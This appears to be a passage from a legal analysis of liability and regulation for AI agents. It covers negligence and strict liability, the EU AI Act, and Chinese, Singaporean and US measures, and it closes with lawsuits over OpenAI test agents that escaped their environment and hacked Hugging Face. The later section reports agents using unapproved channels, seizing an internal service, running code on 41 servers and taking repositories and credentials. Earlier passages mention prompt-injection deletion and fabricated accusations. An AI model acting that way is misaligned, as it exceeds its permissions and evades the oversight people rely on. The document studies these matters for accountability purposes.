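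- **The model provider** would say that it neither chose the subject nor published the post. Its position would worsen if it knew that its model tended to make up accusations and did nothing.
- **OpenClaw's developers** supplied a general tool, and a court would probably want evidence that they encouraged such posts or ignored a known danger.
- **GitHub or a web host** can usually rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content.

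The analysis changes if a human wrote the post or told the agent to write it, because that person would have acted deliberately. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls the account an "alleged" AI agent and notes that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. In a lawsuit, the agent's instructions and logs would be the most important evidence.

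If the agent had belonged to the example company's service, Shambaugh would have had a named business to sue. That helps people harmed by agents, but it also makes the company the obvious defendant, even when a subscriber asked for the post.

### Which rule courts should adopt

Scholars disagree about what should happen when nobody did anything obviously wrong.

Ryan Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues that negligence should apply to machines that do people's work at least as safely as people. He argues that stricter rules for machines would discourage businesses from replacing a dangerous human with a safer machine. Andrew Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, identifies the main weakness of relying on negligence: AI errors can be so hard to predict that a careful user is not at fault, and the victim gets nothing. Supporters can answer that the standard of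 care rises as people learn about failures. A deletion caused by hidden text might have been unforeseeable in 2022, but it is not now. This answer works well for prompt injection, but it does little for the first victim of each new kind of failure, who still bears the loss that others learn from.

Strict liability would protect that first victim, who would not have to prove fault. Gabriel Weil supports it for harms from advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Strict liability also gives a business a reason to consider whether an agent should do a risky job at all, whereas negligence law mostly concerns how carefully the job was done. Critics worry that it would ruin small firms for accidents they could not have prevented. One reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the business can spread it through prices and insurance,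 while Priya can't. But a firm with $480,000 of yearly revenue cannot pay a $5 million judgment under any liability rule, so strict liability would not reliably compensate victims unless firms had to carry insurance.

The third position treats an agent as a tool and its user as the person who acts. This avoids questions about machine minds and fits the August ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. But when an agent harms someone else, the loss falls on the user, who often could not see what the agent was doing or stop it. A defender can correctly reply that the victim may still sue the maker of a defective tool and that the company is also using the tool, but these replies bring back the questions of defect and control that the tool theory was supposed to avoid.

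Schneier's proposal to apply ordinary agency principles is the most sensible starting point for a connected service, as long as the operator usually counts as the principal. The court would compare the agent's act with what a careful human assistant would have done. A victim would not need to find the engineer's mistake, and the operator would not pay for accidents that a careful assistant would also have caused. The subscriber should be liable for requesting something harmful or ignoring a clear warning. Abbott's worry about penalising automation applies much less here, because a company that replaced a clerk with an agent would have been liable for the clerk's carelessness too.

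### Who pays Priya

| Route | Best defendant | Main obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company | Proving that deleted files are damaged property | Good |
| US product liability | The company | Whether the service is a product, and the same property problem | Doubtful |
| EU directive, if she lived in Berlin | The company | Her business records are excluded | Good for the family photos only |
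| Employee analogy | The company | A court would have to extend the rule | Uncertain |
| Intentional torts and computer crime | The attacker | Finding the attacker | Strong claim, little chance of money |
| Defamation | Nobody | The agent said nothing false about her | None |

Suppose a California jury accepts the negligence claim and assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 20% to the attacker, 10% to Daniel and 10% to Priya, who kept no backup. Her 10% share reduces the $30,000 to $27,000. California lets a claimant collect all of her financial losses from any one of the responsible defendants, so she can demand the full $27,000 from the company. The company can then seek about $3,000 from Daniel and $6,000 from the attacker. If Daniel pays and nobody finds the attacker, the company bears about $24,000 of the loss.

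The company could survive that, but the same review page could hijack the agents of 50 subscribers in one afternoon. Fifty claims like Priya's would total $1.35 million, nearly three times the company's yearly revenue. Once the company ran out of money, the claimants would probably turn to the model provider, which would seek reimbursement under the indemnity in its contract with the company.

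## Finding which AI regulations apply to the service

An AI regulation can make a company change its service before anything goes wrong, and an authority can enforce it without finding a victim. Priya Shah, by contrast, can claim compensation only after she has lost her files. The most detailed AI regulation is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which also covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU.

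### How the EU AI Act covers agents

The AI Act never uses the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and issues guidance on them, considered adding agents to the Act in this year's amendments but decided against it. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are wide enough for the rules on AI systems and general-purpose models to apply to agents too. The Commission calls these views "only preliminary", and MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports doubts about whether every agent counts as an AI system. The example service almost certainly counts as one, because it combines a model with an interface and tools.

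The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the amendments final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

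| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems launched before August |
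| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The new ban can apply even to a service that isn't meant to produce such images. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it covers systems that could foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. If the example company's agent can use an image generator, the company needs a filter now that blocks these images.

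### Provider or deployer

The Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than a purely personal activity.

The example company is a provider, even though it rents its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) give a nearly identical example, in which a company offers consumers an AI agent under its own name. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The business that supplies the model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, which carries separate duties.

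Maria Lopez is not a deployer when she uses the agent to arrange a family visit. The restaurant owner who uses it to rank cooks is a deployer, because that is a professional use. A freelancer who uses it for work is also a deployer, so the company cannot assume that everyone on a consumer plan is outside the Act. The company is both a provider and a deployer if it uses its own agent to answer customers' complaints.

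The company is already the provider of the system and would remain so if it trained the rented model further. That training could also make it the provider of a new general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is far more than a small company could afford.

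A change of purpose matters more for business customers. Under Article 25, a business takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment agency subscribes to the example service, writes its own instructions for the agent and uses it to screen job applications, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation that only the example company has. The company would have to cooperate unless it had clearly told customers not to turn its agent into a high-risk system.

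### High-risk uses

Under the EU AI Act, AI is high-risk when it is a safety component in certain regulated products or when its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

Most errands in these areas are not high-risk, because the list mainly covers systems that help one party judge another. It covers the software a bank uses to score Maria's credit and systems that rank job applicants, but not an agent that fills in her loan application or writes a job application.

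Human review does not change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. The restaurant owner's careful check of the ranking may satisfy the model providers' usage policies, but the ranking is still a high-risk use under EU law. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as putting files in order, but not if the system profiles people, which scoring cooks on their experience probably does.

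From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, log what it does, design it so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Orrick notes that systems already on the market are exempt until someone substantially modifies them. A service that switches to a new model every few months may lose that exemption.

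Some agents may be unable to meet these duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The example company should therefore keep its service out of the high-risk class.

### When the user chooses the task

A general-purpose agent is hard to classify because the subscriber decides what it does. The company may not know that one of its 2,000 subscribers is using the agent to screen job applicants. Under the Act, classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. There are two ways to apply this test to a general-purpose agent.

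The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret a system's intended purpose broadly. If a provider presents its system as useful for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, those tasks count as part of its intended purpose. The whole system is then high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not prevent this classification if the provider's advertising promotes that use.

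On the narrow view, a provider intends only the uses it describes. A service described as one that "handles your online chores" would not be high-risk, because that description does not cover recruitment. If a customer repurposed it for recruitment, Article 25 would move the duties for high-risk systems to that customer. The company would need little more than an accurate description of its product.

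The narrow view fits the definition better, because a use that a provider merely could have foreseen is not one it intended. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for some of these cases. But the narrow view also rewards vagueness, since a company could advertise an agent that "does anything", profit from recruiters who rely on that claim, and leave the legal duties to them. The broad view prevents this, but it makes nearly every general assistant high-risk unless its provider writes a long list of exclusions. The Commission's text is only a draft, but national authorities will probably start from the final version.

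The company can satisfy both views by excluding the uses in Annex III and making sure its product matches. It should do the following before December 2027:

1. List everything the agent can do outside the service, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats this inventory as a provider's first task.
2. Put the same exclusions in the terms, the sign-up page, the help pages and the advertising.
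3. Remove features that invite excluded uses, such as a connection to recruitment software.
4. Have the software refuse obvious cases, such as a request to score a folder of CVs.

The fourth step will miss some cases, and data-protection law limits how closely the company may read its subscribers' tasks. Neither view requires the company to catch everyone. But if it learns that 50 recruiters use the agent every day and does nothing, an authority is unlikely to believe that the company excludes recruitment.

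### Transparency duties

The transparency rules already apply, and they affect the example service far more than the high-risk rules do. A provider must design its system so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's test for an obvious case is that an average person in the audience would have "almost no doubt left", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

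The European Commission expects agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If the provider cannot predict when an agent will meet a person, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet one. At key steps, such as when it asks for authorization, it should also remind the user that it is an AI. Conventus Law, commenting on a draft with similar wording, said that expecting agents to disclose whom they act for meaningfully expands the Act, which does not mention the person behind an agent.

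| What the agent does | Does the other side need a notice? |
|---|---|
| Emails a landlord to arrange a viewing | Yes |
| Orders ink through a shop's checkout software | No, if no person takes part on the shop's side |
| Chats with a shop's human support worker | Yes |
| Drafts a letter that Maria reads, corrects and sends herself | No |
| Sends an email that Maria could have stopped but did not read | Yes |

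"Sent by an AI assistant for Maria Lopez" covers both disclosures. The company should put it at the top of the email, because the Act requires a clear notice by the time of the first interaction, and a reader may not reach the end of a long message.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The agent's emails to people probably need such a mark, while its intermediate steps do not. The grace period for older services ended on 2 December, so the company should ask its model provider whether the model's text is already marked and whether the mark survives in an email. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice. Companies that do not sign it may face more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

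Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. A subscriber who runs a local news site would have this duty.

National authorities will enforce these rules against the example company. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises companies that supply both the model and the system, so it would oversee OpenAI's Dots but not the example service. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a company with $480,000 of revenue could be fined up to $14,400, though an order to change the service could cost it more.

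### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls it the world's first framework written specifically for AI agents that plan and act by themselves. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote it, issued an update on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

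Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, build technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The example company could do this by setting spending limits, naming a manager responsible for the agent, adding an approval screen, and giving users a short lesson at sign-up on what not to delegate.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers organisations that build their own agents and those that deploy someone else's. After an accident, a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

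### China's measures on OpenClaw and other agents

China's first measures concerned OpenClaw, the open-source agent tool. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing copies for possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. The industry ministry published security guidelines through its vulnerability database, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

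In May, three government bodies issued a broader policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. The policy separates decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. The user always keeps the final say. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office and entertainment agents, the policy relies mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

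The Chinese government wants AI agents to be safer and more widely used. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control among the dangers, but also cites a national target of more than 70% adoption for agents and similar products by 2027.

Only some of China's measures are binding:

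| Measure in 2026 | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| March notices about OpenClaw | In practice, on the bodies that received them |
| March security warnings to the public | No |
| Implementation Opinions, 8 May | They direct officials; Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) treats them as preparation for later rules |
| Interim Measures on humanlike AI, in force from 15 July | Yes, on services that offer sustained emotional interaction |
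| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes, 7 September | It guides courts on fault, platform liability and evidence |
| Industry convention on agents, 4 November | No, the 20 founding organisations regulate themselves |

The July measures had the most visible effect. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that two of the largest consumer apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, announced they would switch off custom agents by the day the rules took effect, although the rules exclude workplace assistants and customer-service bots. Users also faced losing their saved conversations. A company that lets subscribers give their agents a personality should check whether the rules cover that feature before it offers the service in China.

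### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI agents, and the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than regulation. Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, but this demand was not a regulation.

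Federal prosecutors can still use existing criminal law. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an executive order directs them to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and that the order cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that investigators would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks a company that tests its agents recklessly could also be charged. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intent to the company behind it.

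Two proposals in Congress would change who is liable for harm, though neither is law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Both are aimed at developers, so an operator that rents a model would need to check how the final text defines "developer."

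State law fills part of the gap. California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The state's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. Operators can avoid liability under that law by giving clear notice that the bot is a bot. Other Californian statutes are unlikely to apply to a company of this size, since one covers developers of the most powerful models and another covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. An operator must repeat this check for each state where it has subscribers.

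### Whether liability can replace rules

Supporters of liability argue that a company knows more about its own product than a regulator does. If it has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution, and nobody has to predict in advance what an agent will do. They can point to some evidence from the EU, where companies spent two years preparing for high-risk AI requirements whose details had not been written. The organisations writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed the rules.

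The argument assumes that a court will make someone pay, and for agents this is uncertain. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a human did it, yet no one would be held responsible under current law. Even someone with a clear claim may recover little from a small operator. Many harms are also too small or too hard to detect to lead to a lawsuit. If an agent sends a line of medical information to a scheduling service, the patient may never find out, and no lawyer would take a case worth a few dollars.

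Defenders can reasonably answer that Congress could close the gaps by making developers strictly liable and requiring insurance, but this would take new legislation, which the White House says is unnecessary. Liability also works well alongside basic rules. For example, a duty to identify an agent costs almost nothing to meet and helps an injured person find someone to sue. Existing American liability law is therefore a weak substitute for regulation, though a reformed version could achieve much of what regulation would. The lack of federal rules makes an operator's risk harder to predict, because the operator may not learn what reasonable care required until a jury decides that it fell short.

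### Results for the example service

The table is for a company that sells its agent to consumers in all four places. The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act and leaves AI mostly to existing regulators.

| Place | AI-specific law that binds the company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act, as a provider. The service is probably not high-risk if the company consistently excludes the uses in Annex III | Identify the agent and its user now, arrange machine-readable marking, and finish the exclusions before December 2027 |
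| UK | No general AI statute. Data-protection and consumer law apply | Use the same AI notice and follow the regulators' guidance on agents |
| California | The bot law, and AB 316 if someone sues | Use the same AI notice and prepare to defend its precautions in court |
| Singapore | None specific to agents. The framework is voluntary | Use the framework's four parts as a checklist and keep the result |

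The rules for the same task can still depend on where the customer is. If the restaurant owner is in Dublin, the company should refuse to rank the cooks, because from December 2027 that feature could make it the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. In London or Singapore, no general AI statute prevents the ranking, although discrimination and privacy law still apply. In Sacramento, state employment regulations cover automated tools that help choose staff, so the owner could be liable if the agent's ranking discriminated. Excluding the feature in all four places would be simpler than maintaining four versions of the product, and few customers subscribe to a shopping agent to hire staff.

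## The lawsuits over OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The United States mostly relies on existing liability law to govern AI agents, and two lawsuits in San Francisco will test how that law applies to a break-in no human requested. California and a nonprofit law group are separately suing OpenAI over agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What happened, and what OpenAI has acknowledged

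In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for solutions to the test. Redwood Research, a safety group that investigated the incident, counted about 700 agents in the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

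These were internal research agents, not a service that customers used. Most of the activity came from a prototype model that OpenAI never intended to release. The lawsuits are therefore relevant to operators only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because the laws involved apply to ordinary businesses as well as research labs.

OpenAI's report also records what its staff saw beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
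|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents exchanging messages through a channel nobody had approved, and some reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff investigated and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed after repairs |
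| 19 July | A further alert started the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs before the breach. OpenAI concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is clear only in hindsight.

### From the states' letter to California's lawsuit

In August, 15 states took the first official step by writing to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability. Such a letter also makes deleting anything risky, because courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

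California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

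Bonta sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first state lawsuit over the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these main allegations:

- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
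- OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies.
- OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- OpenAI answered subpoenas (formal demands for evidence) with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

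OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The two sides disagree about who discovered the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. If the report is right, OpenAI's monitoring detected the attack, but about a week too late.

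### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money.

That makes the claim about misleading statements a promising part of Bonta's case. The court can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with the events described in its own report. OpenAI can answer that it did have monitoring, and that promising safeguards doesn't mean promising they will never fail. Much will depend on the exact words, because courts often treat a word like "robust" as sales talk but can check a specific claim, such as that staff watch every test, against the facts.

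A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that many people share, such as clean air or a passable road. The state can ask a court to order the responsible party to end it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. The companies had to help pay to remove the paint. Bonta similarly accuses OpenAI of knowingly creating a hazard.

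But lead paint stays on the walls, while the attack on Hugging Face ended in July and mainly hurt one company. To show a continuing danger to the public, Bonta needs the other incidents and evidence that OpenAI's testing is still unsafe. The figure of 80 doesn't show how serious the incidents were, because a "loss of control" could be anything from a blocked attempt to a real intrusion. OpenAI will also point to the safeguards it has added since. Some courts have been wary of stretching nuisance law this far. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers.

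### What the penalties could add up to

The UCL allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends more on how a court counts violations than on the amount per violation. The following calculation only illustrates this, and assumes that the state proves its case and the judge imposes the maximum for every violation.

| Counting rule | Count | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Per incident, Hugging Face only | 1 | $2,500 |
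| Per incident, all the losses of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Per hostile act, from OpenAI's report | 59 | $147,500 |

The 59 hostile acts are one for each of the 41 servers on which agents ran code, the four repositories they downloaded, and the 14 user credentials they found and shared. A broader definition of an act could include all 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face counted, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). At $2,500 each, those actions would come to $44 million.

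A court could count violations differently for the allegation of deception. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false sales pitch. Later courts have counted marketing material in a similar way. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of medical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 242,000 violations, under the UCL and a related law on false advertising. OpenAI could therefore owe more for a safety promise on a popular website than for the break-in.

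Judges also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the defendant can afford. An injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than a fine based on the number of incidents, because an order that restricted testing could delay new models. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

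Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September, seven weeks before California did. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the CDAFA, California's computer-access law, by entering Hugging Face's systems, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". It also relies on AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

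The CDAFA lets the owner or lessee of a computer or its data sue over a break-in, and LASST is neither. LASST is therefore suing under the UCL, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Private claimants can't collect damages or civil penalties under the UCL, and LASST asks only for injunctions, lawyers' fees and any other relief the court finds proper. Hugging Face could have sued for its own losses. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face had not acted.

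To have standing under the UCL, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is good authority for treating this as a loss. In that case, California's Supreme Court accepted the staff time that a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The court required that the work serve a mission the association already had and not be preparation for the lawsuit.

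LASST probably has standing on the facts it alleges. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST diverted no resources because it briefs people about AI incidents anyway, or that LASST, as a group of litigators, was only preparing to sue. Timesheets showing which projects lost staff hours would help LASST.

The CDAFA covers someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes access to it. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports two versions of LASST's argument on knowledge: that the agents themselves acted knowingly, or that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

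One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that, a court could treat the employee's knowledge as the company's, but courts have no settled way to treat a model's text as knowledge. LASST would also have to explain why an agent should count as an employee to show what OpenAI knew, but as a tool to show that OpenAI caused the access.

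Wilful blindness is also hard to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the June and July alerts, which looks more like poor judgment than deliberate avoidance. The team that noticed the agents' messages in May did not run the July response, and the leaders of that response did not realise what the messages meant. Even if a court combined everything the employees knew, that would show only that OpenAI knew agents could get onto the internet, not that they were about to enter Hugging Face.

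AB 316 does not help LASST, which still has to prove knowledge. The statute also refers to AI that harmed "the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that the AI harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST would answer that its lost staff hours are also a harm.

**Causation.** LASST has a stronger argument that OpenAI caused the access. OpenAI set the task, ran the agents on its own infrastructure and switched off safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. According to Lotz, LASST adds that OpenAI gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The Ninth Circuit ruled in Perplexity's favor because a user had directed the visit to Amazon, but no user directed the access here.

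OpenAI's best reply is that it built barriers and the agents found unknown flaws in them. That reply is less convincing because OpenAI already knew, when the tests resumed on 7 July, that agents had seized control of one of its internal systems. A court could find that a further escape was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted who the victim would be.

One part of the injunction that LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization or causing such access, including through its agents. OpenAI could obey that order and still have the same kind of accident again, because it did not know about the break-in until afterwards. An order requiring particular controls during tests would do more to prevent a repeat, though a judge may hesitate to design them.

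### When a user did set the task

An operator's agent normally has a user, but the user may not have asked for the harmful act. Suppose a subscriber asks the example company's agent for the cheapest room at a particular hotel, and the agent finds an employee's password in a public document and uses it to read the hotel's unpublished rates.

| | Comet on Amazon | The hotel search | OpenAI's test |
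|---|---|---|---|
| What a person asked for | Shopping in the user's account | The cheapest room | Solutions to hacking exercises in a closed environment |
| Who chose to enter the restricted system | The user, according to the Ninth Circuit | The agent | The agents |
| Whose instructions and safeguards shaped the agent | Perplexity's | The company's and its model provider's | OpenAI's |
| Most likely to have caused the access | The user | The company | OpenAI |

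The subscriber caused the visit to the hotel's website but arguably did not cause the use of a stolen password. The company more plausibly caused that, because its software carried out the login. On the first occasion, though, the company probably did not know what the agent was doing either, so a CDAFA claim might fail against both. If the hotel suffered a loss that the law compensates, it could still sue the company for negligence, which does not require knowledge.

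If the hotel complains, the company does nothing, and the same thing happens a week later, a court could much more easily find that the company knew. If the subscriber had instead typed "log in with this password I found", the subscriber would be the obvious defendant, and the hotel would ask why the company's software followed the instruction.

### Why criminal charges would be difficult

No prosecutor had filed charges over the incident by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Justice Department policy requires federal prosecutors in CFAA cases to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. *The legal questions raised by agentic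 AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes law professor Paul Ohm, who told the Senate that OpenAI's reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, so prosecutors who charge the company must still show that an employee had that intent.

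The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks existing cases support a CFAA theory. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across a network and did more damage than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable without intending the damage. They give less support for liability when the access itself was unintended. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant its update to reach the car, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

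Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, gave Johnson a stronger argument, though it applies to future cases. Kajunju argued that only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know agents would do this, and that after several repeats, the next incident is at least "knowing". This may go too far for a criminal trial, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing about a particular break-in. The argument would be more persuasive in a negligence case, on the question of whether the break-in was foreseeable.

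Congress may change the law. Mills reports that the Hawley-Murphy bill would also extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", a term that could cover businesses that only rent a model. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act.

### Incidents at other companies

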